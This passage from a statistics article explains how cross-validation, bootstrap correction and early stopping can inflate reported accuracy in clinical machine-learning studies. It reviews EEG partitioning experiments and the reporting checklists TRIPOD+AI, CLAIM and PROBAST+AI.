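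Using five folds, each with 16 sick and 24 healthy patients, avoids this because the researchers can calculate an AUC within each fold. But they then compare only 1,920 of the 9,600 possible pairs of sick and healthy patients, which adds some noise. O'Connell and Speiser show that leaving out one pair at a time removes this noise, but it would take 9,600 training runs.

### Repeating the splits

The score from a single run of five-fold cross-validation depends partly on which patients happen to share a fold. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) measured how much repeated random splits help by calculating how much larger a single test set would have to be to give an equally precise score. They tested on 20 per cent of the data in each split.

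In a simulation with 1,000 training cases, 200 splits were equivalent to a test set about 5 times as large for ridge regression (a stable linear method), 10 times as large for a small neural network, and 15 times as large for a method based on random features. On real tissue images and customer reviews, 20 splits were equivalent to a test set up to about 11 times as large.

Five times a 20 per cent test set is the whole data set, so the result for ridge regression is about what one would expect from testing every case. The larger gains come from having many different models score each case, which averages out mistakes specific to one model. Eve and colleagues measured only the error in estimating each model's performance and left out the variation in how good the models were. They also split the tissue images individually, so their figures do not measure how much repeated patient-level splits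 would help.

Repeating cross-validation never removes the uncertainty due to the limited number of patients, and it makes it easier to mistake the fold scores for independent results. If the hypothetical study repeats five-fold cross-validation 20 times, it has 100 fold scores. At 85 per cent accuracy, their standard deviation is about 5.6 points. Dividing by √100 gives a standard error of about 0.56 points and a 95 per cent interval of ±1.1 points, which is far narrower than even 200 independent patients would give.

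### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation keeps the choice of settings separate from the reported score. With ten candidate settings, it works as follows:

1. Divide the 200 patients into five outer folds of 40.
2. Set one outer fold aside, and divide the other 160 patients into five inner folds of 32.
3. For each setting, train on four inner folds (128 patients) and score the fifth, until every inner fold has been scored. This takes 10 × 5 = 50 training runs.
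4. Choose the setting with the best average score and train a model with it on all 160 patients. This is run 51.
5. Score that model on the 40 patients set aside.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other four outer folds, and average the five scores.

The total is 5 × 51 = 255 training runs. To get a final model, the researchers apply steps 3 and 4 to all 200 patients, which takes another 51 runs. Different outer folds may choose different settings, so the score describes the whole procedure, including the choice of settings. The researchers must also use only the 160 patients when they select features and decide when to stop training.

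The benefit of nested cross-validation can be small. Wilimitis and Walsh predicted death in hospital from 41,121 hospital visits and found an AUC of 0.814 with nesting and 0.818 to 0.821 without it. Both results were slightly below the score on held-out visits. They concluded that the benefit did not justify the extra work in this case, but they had a great deal of data and tried few settings. They recommend nesting when there are many features or settings relative to the number of patients.

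In Roth's results, reporting the best of ten random seeds, which differ only by chance, raised the AUC on average by 0.084 with 200 rows but by only 0.005 with 10,000.

### Is it wasteful to split a small data set?

Collins, Dhiman and colleagues advise against a single split in small studies because it leaves too few patients for both training and testing. Another random split would also give a different model and score. In a study large enough to spare patients for testing, a simple regression model would hardly overfit, as the CRASH-2 example showed, so a split would be less necessary.

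Bootstrap optimism correction trains the final model on everyone and then estimates how much its score flatters it:

1. Train the model on all 200 patients and score it on the same patients. Suppose the AUC is 0.90.
2. Draw 200 patients with replacement, keeping each patient's recordings together, and repeat the entire modelling procedure on them.
3. Score the new model on the patients drawn and on the original 200. The difference is the optimism.
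4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 200 times, and subtract the average optimism from the score in step 1. If the two AUCs average 0.93 and 0.86, the corrected AUC is 0.90 − 0.07 = 0.83.

This works well for regression models with few predictors, but not for models that can memorise patients. About 63 per cent of the original patients are also in each bootstrap sample, so the second score in step 3 is partly measured on training data. If the nearest-neighbour classifier from the first section is right about only half of new patients, it still scores 100 per cent on the patients drawn and about 82 per cent on the original 200. The corrected accuracy is therefore 82 per cent instead of 50.

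Other versions of the bootstrap score each model only on patients who were not drawn (the "out-of-bag" method), or combine that score with the training score (the ".632" method). In the data of Wilimitis and Walsh, the two methods gave nearly the same AUC for a logistic regression, 0.818 and 0.819. For a random forest that predicted length of stay, the average error was 2.84 days with the out-of-bag method and 2.01 days with the .632 method. Cross-validation gave about 2.4 days, within about 1 per cent of the error on held-out visits, so it is the safer choice for flexible models.

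The table compares the methods for the hypothetical study when the researchers choose among ten settings. It leaves out the runs for a final model on all 200 patients. Each method with an inner loop uses five inner folds.

| Method | Patients per scored model | Patients scored | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single split | 120 | 40 | 10 |
| Nested five-fold cross-validation | 160 | 200 | 255 |
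| Nested leave-one-patient-out | 199 | 200 | 10,200 |
| Bootstrap optimism correction, 200 samples | 200 drawn, about 127 different | 200 | 10,200 |

A single split still has advantages. It is the only practical option if one training run takes days, and it tests the finished model. It also makes it easier to stop the researchers from using the test data during development, because a colleague can withhold the data from the 40 test patients. Cross-validation and the bootstrap give a fair estimate only if the computer repeats every step that used the data in each fold or bootstrap sample. If the researchers looked at all 200 patients before deciding which features to calculate, dividing the patients into folds afterwards cannot undo that.

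## How does early stopping bias a reported score?

Each epoch of training produces a new version of the model, so deciding when to stop means choosing among many versions. A study can use nested cross-validation to choose its settings and still use the test patients to decide when to stop training.

### The stopping rule

Researchers stop early because a flexible model goes on fitting its training patients more closely after it has stopped improving on new ones. They first fix a score to monitor on the validation patients, a maximum number of epochs, and the patience, which is how many epochs they will wait for an improvement. They then proceed as follows:

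1. Train for one epoch, save the checkpoint and calculate the monitored score.
2. If the score beats all earlier ones, mark this checkpoint as the best so far. A tie does not count.
3. Stop if the number of epochs since the best checkpoint has reached the patience, or if training has reached the maximum. Otherwise go back to step 1.
4. Restore the best checkpoint.

Suppose the patience is three epochs and the monitored score is the loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives the correct diagnosis a lower probability.

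| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 | (0.50) | (0.47) |

Training stops after epoch 6, and the researchers restore the checkpoint from epoch 3. With a patience of four, training would have reached epochs 7 and 8, which would have given better checkpoints.

The monitored score therefore determines both how many checkpoints there are and how they rank. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, trace this distinction to Prechelt (1998), who compared 14 stopping rules and separated the epoch at which training ends from the checkpoint that researchers keep.

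### Three ways to use held-out patients

| Protocol | Patients who decide when to stop | Patients who supply the score | Bias from stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of epochs | None | Test patients | None |
| Separate sets | Validation patients | Test patients | None |
| One shared set | Validation patients | The same validation patients | Upward |

A fixed number of epochs gives a fair score only if the researchers chose the number without using the test patients. If they try 50, 100 and 300 epochs and report whichever scores best on the test set, they are using the test patients to decide how long to train, just as they would be with early stopping on the test set.

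If the validation set used for early stopping is separate from the test set, the test score is unbiased even when the stopping decision is bad. With a small validation set, early stopping may select a checkpoint that happens to suit those few patients. The model will then do worse on other patients, and the test score will reflect this.

Training is also likely to stop at the wrong point if the validation set shares patients with the training set. The validation score keeps improving as the model learns to recognise those patients, so training continues past the best point for new patients. Choosing settings with a record-level split caused similar harm in the autism study described earlier.

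### The expected maximum of noisy scores

The bias from a shared set can be calculated for a simple case. Suppose that K checkpoints all have the same true accuracy θ. The validation score of checkpoint k is θ + eₖ, where the error eₖ has a standard error of σ. The researchers keep the checkpoint with the highest score and report that score. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected report is

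θ + σ × m(K)

where m(K) is the expected maximum of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

In the hypothetical study, the 40 validation patients have 50 recordings each. With the correlation assumed earlier, these are equivalent to about 78 independent recordings, so an accuracy of 85 per cent has a standard error of 4 points. Choosing the best of ten equally good checkpoints would add about 6 points on average, so the researchers would report an average of 91 per cent.

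In practice the errors are not independent, because all the checkpoints are scored on the same patients and neighbouring checkpoints make mostly the same mistakes. If any two errors have a correlation of ρ, each error can be split into a shared part and a part specific to the checkpoint:

eₖ = σ × (√ρ × c + √(1 − ρ) × uₖ)

Here c and all the uₖ are independent standard normal variables. The shared part c reflects whether these 40 patients happen to be easy or hard. It moves every score by the same amount, so it has no influence on which checkpoint wins, and it averages out to zero over many studies. Only the specific part adds to the bias:

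inflation = σ × √(1 − ρ) × m(K)

With σ at 4 points, this gives the following inflation in percentage points:

| Equally good checkpoints | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 9.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

For ten checkpoints with a correlation of 0.9, the inflation is about 2 points. This would be hard to notice in a single study, where the 95 per cent interval is ±8 points, but it biases every study's score upward.

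The bias is smaller when the checkpoints differ in quality, because luck then decides less often which one is chosen. With two checkpoints and a correlation of 0.9, the bias falls from 0.7 points to less than 0.1 if one of them is truly 4 points better. It is also smaller if the researchers monitor the loss and report the accuracy, since a checkpoint with a lucky loss does not always have a lucky accuracy.

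Cross-validation does not remove the bias. If each held-out fold is used to choose when to stop training the model tested on it, every fold score is inflated, and so is their average. Using more folds makes this worse, because each fold then has fewer patients and its score has a larger σ. With five folds of 40 patients, the inflation in this example stays at about 2 points. With one patient per fold, σ rises to about 25 points and the formula gives an inflation of about 12 points, though this figure is rough because the accuracy for a single patient does not follow a normal distribution.

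### A comparison of five schemes on EEG recordings

The largest direct test of this bias in clinical data comes from Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025), in *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning*. They trained more than 100,000 models on three tasks:

- telling 40 people with Parkinson's disease, off medication, from 41 healthy controls
- telling Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia and healthy controls apart in the 88 people of the AHEPA recordings
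- recognising which fist a person was moving or imagining moving, in 106 healthy volunteers (four classes)

They used four networks (ShallowConvNet, EEGNet, DeepConvNet and T-ResNet) and mostly cut the recordings into four-second windows. Training ran for at most 100 epochs and stopped early if the validation loss had not improved for 15 epochs. They then restored the best checkpoint and reported its balanced accuracy.

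The five schemes were ten-fold cross-validation with a record-level split, ten-fold cross-validation with a patient-level split, leave-one-person-out, and nested versions of the last two. In the three schemes without nesting, the researchers used the same held-out data to decide when to stop training and to calculate the score. In the nested schemes, they set the test patients' data aside and used data from other patients to decide when to stop. For each test set, they repeated the training with different patients for validation and counted the scores of all the resulting models.

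With the record-level split, three of the four networks came close to 100 per cent on both clinical tasks. With the patient-level split, the best network, ShallowConvNet, fell to a median of 85 per cent for Parkinson's and 58 per cent for the dementia task. Those scores still include any bias from early stopping.

### Ten folds, with and without nesting

Nesting lowered ShallowConvNet's median score from 85.4 to 77.1 per cent for Parkinson's, from 58.1 to 57.1 for dementia and from 54.7 to 53.4 for the fist movements. The schemes used the same outer folds, so Del Pup and colleagues could also compare them on identical groups of test people. The median nested score was higher in only 26 of the 120 comparisons across networks and tasks.

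The difference depended heavily on the random seed, which determines which people are in each fold and how training begins. For DeepConvNet on the Parkinson's task, the median without nesting ranged from 53 to 74 per cent across five seeds, and nesting lowered it by 0.1 to 9.7 points. Across all three tasks, nesting lowered this network's median in 12 of 15 comparisons.

Scores also dropped on two other data sets, by 3 to 7 points when the networks had to detect sleep deprivation and by 0.6 to 1.6 points when they had to recognise which of four flickering lights a person was looking at. The second task was so easy that most scores were above 95 per cent, which left little room for inflation.

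Part of these drops comes from smaller training sets rather than early stopping, because nesting holds out some of the training people for validation. In the ten-fold comparison, each model without nesting trained on 90 per cent of the people and each nested model on 81 per cent. For Parkinson's, that is about 73 people against 66.

The OASIS brain scans described earlier give a rough idea of how much training on fewer people lowers accuracy. When the researchers cut the data from 200 people to 34, accuracy on new people fell by about 12 points. If accuracy changes steadily with the logarithm of the number of people, losing a tenth of them lowers it by less than one point. EEG networks may be more sensitive than that. The smaller training set could plausibly explain most of the 1-point drops for ShallowConvNet, but it is unlikely to explain a drop of 8 points.

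Del Pup and colleagues also found that the gap was widest in folds where the score without nesting was high, and took this as further evidence of inflation. Some of this pattern would appear even without inflation. An unusually high score is usually due in part to luck, and training again on slightly different people would tend to lower it.

### One person per fold

The differences were much larger when each fold contained one person. The first number in each cell of this table is the median balanced accuracy when the same person's data were used both to decide when to stop training and to compute the score. The second is the median from nested cross-validation, calculated from the percentage changes that Del Pup and colleagues report.

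| Network | Parkinson's | Dementia | Fist movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShallowConvNet | 99 → 88 | 88 → 63 | 59 → 54 |
| EEGNet | 98 → 77 | 94 → 60 | 54 → 52 |
| DeepConvNet | 100 → 82 | 91 → 52 | 59 → 52 |
| T-ResNet | 91 → 70 | 74 → 45 | 49 → 46 |

On the clinical tasks, the medians fell by 11 to 38 points. The nested score was higher for at most 2 of the 81 people in the Parkinson's data and at most 9 of the 88 in the dementia data. The smaller training set explains almost none of this drop, because the nested models trained on only one fewer person, for example 79 instead of 80.

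The likely reason for such large drops is that each person in the clinical data has only one diagnosis, so a person's score is the share of their windows that the network assigns to that diagnosis. During training, a network may assign more windows to "Parkinson's" after one epoch and more to "healthy" after the next. If training is stopped based on a healthy person's score, the rule keeps a checkpoint that assigns most windows to "healthy", and that person's score is very high. In an extreme case, a useless network gives everyone the same diagnosis, chosen at random after each epoch. Within five epochs, it has a 97 per cent chance of classifying all of the held-out person's windows correctly at least once.

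The results for the fist movements fit this explanation. Each volunteer performed all four movements, so a checkpoint gains nothing by predicting one of them more often, and the medians fell by only 2 to 7 points.

The nested results for individual people also fit this explanation. For DeepConvNet on the Parkinson's task, the scores of the middle half of the people spanned about 89 percentage points, compared with 10 without nesting. At least a quarter of all the people therefore had a score of 11 per cent or less, so the network usually gave nearly all their windows the wrong diagnosis. For some people, the score ranged from almost 0 to almost 100 per cent depending on whose data decided when to stop training, although the training sets differed by only one person.

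These nested scores are fair for networks stopped using one person's data. The networks without nesting were stopped the same way, so the drop in score is a good measure of the inflation. However, the nested scores are a poor guide to what the same networks could achieve with a larger validation set.

### A different network looks best

The choice of scheme also changed which network ranked first. Without nesting, leave-one-person-out ranked DeepConvNet first for Parkinson's and EEGNet first for dementia, but with nesting, ShallowConvNet ranked first on all three tasks. A team that used the same people for early stopping and scoring would therefore have picked a worse network and overstated its accuracy.

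Network size alone does not predict how much a shared set inflates the score. Del Pup and colleagues conclude that shared sets favour larger networks, and describe ShallowConvNet as the smallest of the four. But by their own layer-by-layer counts for the dementia task, EEGNet is the smallest, with about 2,100 parameters, followed by ShallowConvNet with 35,000, DeepConvNet with 276,000 and T-ResNet with 1.1 million. EEGNet lost more than ShallowConvNet on both clinical tasks, and T-ResNet lost less than DeepConvNet on the dementia task. How much a network's predictions change from epoch to epoch may matter more, since this determines ρ in the formula.

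Scores can still be biased when the validation and test sets are separate, because researchers can try several validation people for each test person and keep the one that gives the best test score. DeepConvNet would then reach a median of 100 per cent for Parkinson's, the same as with a shared set. It would beat its shared-set medians on the other two tasks, with 99 per cent for dementia and 64 per cent for the fist movements. Researchers could truthfully report that they used separate people for stopping and testing, even though their scores were inflated. Counting every validation split, as the nested schemes do, prevents this selection.

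Del Pup and colleagues also tried to measure the bias of the ten-fold schemes directly. They set aside a further tenth of the people, ran each scheme on the rest and compared its score with the score on the people set aside. The nested scheme's score was closer to that score in 10 of 12 combinations of network and task, but by at most 2.4 points, while the typical discrepancy was 2 to 11 points. This is weak evidence, because the calculation mixed bias with chance by ignoring the direction of each discrepancy, and because the nested scheme benefited from averaging over ten times as many models.

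Their advice depends on the number of people in the dataset. Above 50, they recommend ten outer and ten inner folds, which takes 100 training runs. For 21 to 50, they recommend testing on one person at a time and using a tenth of the others to decide when to stop training, because a stopping point chosen on a group should work better for new people. For 20 or fewer, they recommend still testing on one person at a time but also using just one to decide when to stop, which takes up to 380 runs. This is hard to reconcile with their argument for using a group. Even with 20 people, a validation set of three or four would be less erratic than a set of one.

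### Stopping compared with other choices

The inflation in these EEG studies is probably close to the worst case. Roth found that stopping on test data raised the AUC by an average of 0.008 across the 2,047 general-purpose data sets described earlier, and raised it in 76 per cent of them. Choosing the best of ten model configurations by their test scores raised the AUC by 0.040, with an increase in 92 per cent of the data sets.

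The formula suggests that stopping had the smaller effect because checkpoints from one training run are versions of the same model and make similar errors. Roth's configurations came from a pool of nine random forests, five logistic regressions and five decision trees, which differ much more from one another. The median data set has about 1,900 rows, or 380 in each of five folds. If the AUC is 0.80 and half the rows are events, the standard error for one fold is about 0.023. Choosing the best of ten equally good candidates would add 0.035 to the reported AUC if their errors were independent, but only 0.008 if their errors had a correlation of 0.95.

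Roth compared the best of ten configurations with one picked at random. The best is often truly better, so only part of the 0.040 is inflation. Chance should matter less in large data sets, yet the gain hardly depended on size. In a separate experiment with 10,000 rows, choosing among configurations still added 0.039, far more than the 0.005 reported earlier for choosing among random seeds. Roth attributes about 90 per cent of the gain at that size to real differences between the algorithms.

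The 0.040 is also only a rough measure of the effect of choosing, because the two versions of the experiment probably differed in some other respect. With a single configuration there is nothing to choose, so the two versions should have had the same AUC on average, but the "leaky" version's was 0.021 lower. Roth puts this down to noise, but noise would have averaged out over so many data sets.

The 0.008 figure for early stopping was also almost unrelated to the size of the data set (a rank correlation of −0.08). An effect of pure chance should shrink as the test set grows, so some of the 0.008 may be a real improvement from stopping at a better time. Roth does not name the algorithm that was stopped early, so it is unclear how far the result applies to neural networks.

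Roth cites Cawley and Talbot, who showed in 2010 that searching through many settings overfits the score used to choose among them, much as training overfits the training data. Early stopping is one such search, over the number of epochs.

### Which score to monitor

When the test patients are separate, the monitored score cannot inflate the result, but it can affect how good the model is. Apicella and colleagues studied this with small neural networks on 26 data tables of at least 1,000 rows, and with a larger network on two collections of everyday images. They trained each network for the full number of epochs and recorded its validation and test scores after each one. They could then work out which checkpoint early stopping with a patience of 20 would have kept, and which they would have kept by choosing among all the checkpoints at the end.

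The table gives the 95th percentile of the shortfall, which is how far the selected checkpoint's test score fell below the best test score of the whole run. One run in twenty had a larger shortfall. The table covers the data tables and networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The macro-F1 score is the average of the per-class F1 scores, and the Matthews coefficient is a correlation between predicted and true classes.

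| Reported score | All epochs, chosen by loss | All epochs, chosen by reported score | Stopped early by loss | Stopped early by reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 12.5% | 10.4% | 17.1% | 19.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 31.2% | 17.1% | 33.5% | 43.4% |
| Matthews coefficient | 16.5% | 10.7% | 18.5% | 32.4% |

Choosing by the score that the study would report worked best when all the checkpoints were available, but that score was the worse choice for early stopping, probably because accuracy moves in steps. If the hypothetical study gives one verdict for each of its 40 validation patients, accuracy can change only by multiples of 2.5 points. It may stay level for 20 epochs while the predicted probabilities and the loss are still improving. The stopping rule then ends training because accuracy has not risen.

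The images gave the opposite result. For networks trained with cross-entropy and stopped early, the shortfall in accuracy was 18.3 per cent when the rule monitored the loss and 3.0 per cent when it monitored accuracy. A possible explanation, from earlier work that Apicella and colleagues cite, is that a few confidently wrong predictions can raise the average loss while accuracy holds steady or improves. Monitoring the C-Loss, which limits how much a single case can contribute, reduced the shortfall to 1.6 per cent. On the data tables, however, the C-Loss was worse than cross-entropy for macro-F1 and the Matthews coefficient.

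No single score was best throughout. The percentages exaggerate the harm from a bad choice, because the best test score of a whole run is the maximum of many noisy scores, and even an ideal rule would appear to fall short of it. A patience of 20 is also very short for the data tables, where training could last 20,000 epochs, and Apicella and colleagues tried no other value. Researchers could avoid part of the problem by monitoring the loss with a long patience, saving every checkpoint, and then choosing among them by the score they care about.

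### Doing without early stopping

Training for a fixed number of epochs needs no validation patients for stopping, and it can also produce a better model. Sierra, McLean and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible and Extensible Framework for Benchmarking Competing Risks Survival Models*, compared fixed-length training with early stopping on 1,936 patients with breast cancer. The models predicted the risk of dying from the cancer over time, accounting for the possibility of dying from something else first. Two of them, DeSurv and DeepHit, were neural networks.

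Sierra and colleagues used the inner folds of nested cross-validation to choose settings such as network size. They trained either for 300 epochs or with early stopping in the inner folds, with a patience of 20. They did not use the outer test patients to decide when to stop, so both scores were free of this bias. Training for 300 epochs gave better calibration and net benefit, and mostly better ranking of patients, especially for DeSurv. However, DeepHit did slightly better on one measure of ranking with early stopping. Its loss includes a term that rewards correct ranking, so early stopping based on this loss would be expected to favour ranking.

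This does not show that early stopping is harmful in general. The rule monitored each network's own loss, while the researchers chose the settings by a version of the Brier score averaged over time. These two criteria could conflict, and Sierra and colleagues suspect they did. The candidate settings also included other protections against overfitting, such as randomly switching off parts of the network during training, which would leave less overfitting for early stopping to prevent. The comparison also covers only one data set.

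Fixing the number of epochs also helps with the final model. If the researchers in the hypothetical study train on all 200 patients after cross-validation, they have no held-out patients left for deciding when to stop. They can use the typical number of epochs from the inner folds, although the best number may change somewhat with more patients.

Another option is to decide when to stop from the training data alone. Mahsereci, Lassner and colleagues (2017), in *Early Stopping without a Validation Set*, start from the dilemma that a small validation set gives unreliable decisions and a large one takes data away from training. Their method uses the gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss. Every training example gives a slightly different gradient, and training follows the average. Once that average is no larger than the differences between examples would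 produce by chance, further steps mostly fit noise. The rule is to stop when

1 − (M ÷ D) × Σ (gₖ² ÷ sₖ²) > 0

M is the number of training examples and D is the number of parameters. For parameter k, gₖ is the average gradient and sₖ² is the gradient's variance across examples. If every average gradient is one standard error from zero, each gₖ² equals sₖ² ÷ M and the left side is 0. Training therefore stops when the average gradients are, on average, less than one standard error from zero.

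Mahsereci and colleagues tested the rule on regression models and small neural networks. When they trained a logistic regression on breast cancer data, the validation loss fell throughout training and so never indicated when to stop, but their rule did. With the extra calculation, a neural network's gradient step takes about 1.25 times as much computation.

In the hypothetical study, this method would allow the 40 validation patients to be added to the test set. That would reduce the standard error from 5.6 to 4.0 percentage points, assuming one verdict per patient and 85 per cent accuracy. But the rule assumes that the training examples are independent, and the 6,000 training recordings come from only 120 patients. If the gradients of one patient's recordings have a correlation of 0.5, the true variance of the average gradient is about 25 times what the rule assumes. Training would then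 stop too late, after the model had begun to fit peculiarities of those 120 patients. A natural correction would be to average the gradients within each patient first and set M to 120, but the researchers would need to test this before relying on it.

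## What should a study report about its split, uncertainty and stopping rule?

Unless a paper describes how the researchers tested their model, readers cannot tell whether a reported accuracy of 85 per cent comes from new patients, from more recordings of the training patients, or from the patients the researchers used to decide when to stop training. Several checklists cover what to report, but they have gaps, and many papers do not follow them.

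### Reporting a study and judging it

A reporting guideline lists what authors should describe. TRIPOD+AI (Collins and colleagues) applies to any study that develops or tests a clinical prediction model. CLAIM (Tejani and colleagues) has 44 items for studies of AI in medical imaging. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) covers studies of how accurately an AI-based test diagnoses a disease.

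A risk-of-bias tool, by contrast, helps readers judge whether a score is likely to be systematically too high or too low. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) has 16 questions about a model's development and 18 about its evaluation. Reviewers answer each on a scale from "yes" to "no", or with "no information", and then rate the risk of bias in the evaluation as low, high or unclear.

If the researchers in the hypothetical study divide their 10,000 recordings at random and say so, they have reported the split clearly, but a reviewer using PROBAST+AI would have good reason to rate the risk of bias as high. If they do not mention the unit of splitting, the reviewer may have to answer "no information". Collins and colleagues state that TRIPOD+AI is not a tool for appraising quality, and a study could follow every item and still report a biased score.

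Poor reporting can make it impossible to judge bias. In *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a review of models for a dangerous complication of pregnancy, the reviewers mainly used an older version of PROBAST to assess bias, partly to compare their results with earlier reviews. They also explain that many of the studies gave no details of tuning or of safeguards against leakage, so a full assessment with the new version would mostly have measured missing information instead of bias.

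### What the checklists cover

The table shows the relevant items, with their numbers in brackets. The PROBAST+AI numbers refer to its questions about evaluation.

| | TRIPOD+AI | CLAIM, 2024 update | PROBAST+AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of splitting | Use and partition of the data (12a); participants and events in each analysis (21) | Level at which the sets are separate, generally the patient or higher (20) | Evidence that the split avoided leakage (4.5) |
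| Size of the test set | Justification of the size (10) | Size and how the authors chose it (21) | Evidence that the size was reasonable (4.2) |
| Confidence intervals | Intervals for all performance estimates (23a) | Standard deviations or confidence intervals (29); precision of diagnostic accuracy (38) | No question |
| Stopping rule | Not named, but "all model building steps" (12c) | Monitoring of training and criteria for stopping (25); choice of the final model (26) | Not named, but repetition of all development steps in resampling (4.6) |

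The main TRIPOD+AI checklist does not name the unit of splitting, so authors could write that they "randomly divided the data 60:20:20" and believe they had covered item 12a. The TRIPOD+AI glossary rules out any overlap in participants, but authors filling in the checklist may not read it.

Item 21 can still reveal a record-level split. If the researchers shuffled the 10,000 recordings, almost every patient would have recordings in all three sets, and the patient counts for the sets would add up to about 600 instead of 200. This check works only if the researchers count patients rather than recordings.

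Tejani and colleagues are more direct in CLAIM, where they ask authors to state the level of splitting in both the abstract and the methods. They also advise authors who use public data to keep the established split, so that readers can compare results across papers. This advice conflicts with patient-level splitting when the established split separates images but not patients, as the official split of the Nickparvar brain-tumour collection apparently does. Separating patients should take priority, because even a fair comparison of inflated scores does not show how well any of the models would do on new patients.

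TRIPOD+AI is worded more strictly than CLAIM on uncertainty. It says authors should report confidence intervals even in the abstract, along with the numbers of participants and events. CLAIM's item 29 lets authors give a standard deviation instead, which may measure something different. If a model outlines tumours in 500 images, the standard deviation of its scores shows how much its performance varies from image to image. That figure stays roughly the same however many images the researchers test, whereas a confidence interval for the average score narrows as they add independent patients.

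Neither main checklist includes an instruction to account for several records per patient when calculating an interval. TRIPOD+AI has items on differences between clusters, but its examples of clusters are hospitals and countries, not patients.

PROBAST+AI has no question about intervals because Moons and colleagues separate bias from imprecision. Their question about sample size may draw attention to a small test set, but a study rated "low risk of bias" can still have an imprecise score.

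Only CLAIM mentions the stopping rule, and authors can satisfy its wording by writing that they "stopped after 15 epochs without an improvement in the loss" without saying which patients' data they used to calculate the loss. Readers then can't tell whether the reported score is fair or inflated.

Authors using TRIPOD+AI have to recognise early stopping as one of their "model building steps". Reviewers using PROBAST+AI similarly have to recognise it as a form of model selection, because it involves choosing a checkpoint. Moons and colleagues write that the evaluation data should ideally differ from the data used for training, model selection and tuning, so a reviewer who finds that a study used its test patients to decide when to stop training could reasonably answer "no" to question 4.5 or 4.6.

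Reviewers using PROBAST+AI also check whether the predictors would be available when doctors intend to use the model (question 2.4). No description of the split would reveal this. The hospital models that predicted death from diagnostic codes finalised after discharge would fail the check.

### How far papers fall short

Companies that want to sell medical AI in the United States have a further reason to report confidence intervals. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) emphasises measuring variability and reporting confidence intervals in its recommendations, according to *Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024). The paper cites FDA guidance on diagnostic tests and federal regulations for two types of image-analysis software. It also quotes a 2023 paper in which FDA staff wrote that many developers may underrate the importance of statistical analysis.

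Christodoulou and colleagues examined all 221 papers on segmentation at the 2023 MICCAI conference. In 54.8 per cent of them, the authors gave no measure of variability. In about 21 per cent, they gave a standard deviation, mostly without explaining how they had calculated it. Only one paper included confidence intervals, yet in 83 per cent the authors claimed that their method outperformed the best existing ones. MICCAI's reproducibility checklist already included a measure of variation, so a checklist was evidently not enough.

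The researchers estimated the missing intervals for 77 papers. They used results from an earlier competition to work out how the standard deviation of a segmentation score usually depends on its average, then combined each paper's estimated standard deviation with its number of test cases. On data from 56 other competitions, the estimated intervals were close to the real ones.

The score was the Dice coefficient, which runs from 0 for no overlap with the correct outline to 1 for a perfect match. The typical interval for the best method was 0.03 wide, while its typical lead over the second-best method was 0.01. In 65 per cent of the papers, the second-best method's average lay inside the best method's interval. Those papers' claims may still be right, because testing both methods on the same images can make the comparison more precise, but the papers gave readers no interval for either method.

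They excluded papers with only a random training-test split and no validation set, whose authors might have used the test set to choose their model. Readers have the same reason to doubt a study that uses early stopping but mentions only two sets.

For *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025) screened 46 papers on surgical AI from MICCAI 2023. Of these papers, 47 per cent explicitly reported an untouched test set, and in 37 per cent it was unclear whether there was one.

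When Reinke and colleagues screened 89 papers from the 2025 conference, the share of unclear cases had risen to 74 per cent. They used a simpler procedure the second time, which may explain some of the increase. But it did not shift the results in general, since most of their other figures changed by only a few percentage points. Either way, there is no sign that reporting improved.

Only one of the 46 papers from 2023 gave confidence intervals. Of the studies with hierarchical data, such as many video frames from each patient, 5 per cent explicitly allowed for that structure. Reinke and colleagues measured how much this matters by calculating bootstrap intervals in two ways, once by resampling individual frames and once by resampling whole videos and then frames within them.

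For models that outlined surgical instruments, tested on 2,231 frames from ten videos, resampling whole videos rather than single frames typically gave intervals more than twice as wide. For models that recognised surgical actions, tested on 3,946 frames from 45 videos, the intervals were 7 to 13 times as wide, depending on the score. For one measure of accuracy they were 7.2 times as wide, which is the width one would expect from about 76 independent frames. A study that reports a "95 per cent bootstrap interval" should therefore also state whether it resampled patients or records.

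Audits based on CLAIM are broader but less precise. *Assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) reporting methodology in glioma MRI studies* covers 138 brain tumour papers from 2018 to 2021, which met an average of 20 of the original 42 items. Some were published before the checklist first appeared in 2020, so their authors could not have followed it. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis* reviews studies on inflammation around dental implants and reports average compliance of 73 per cent. These studies consistently described their training and how they selected a model, but few gave estimates of uncertainty and only one justified its sample size.

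A paper can score high on CLAIM without stating its stopping rule, because the item on training also covers data augmentation and all the other training settings. A reviewer may tick that item for a paper that describes the learning rate but never explains when training ended. Auditors would need to score the stopping rule separately and record which patients' data it used.

Authors' claims to have followed a checklist are not fully reliable either. *Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging*, a European Society of Radiology summary, describes a review by Kocak, Keles and Akinci D'Antonoli of papers that cited the CLAIM checklist. In 59 per cent of the papers, authors mentioned following the checklist but gave no proof. When the reviewers checked claims item by item, an average of 81 per cent were valid.

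### A model description

The researchers in the hypothetical study could describe their work as follows. The numbers of configurations and seeds, the date and the results for each diagnosis are invented.

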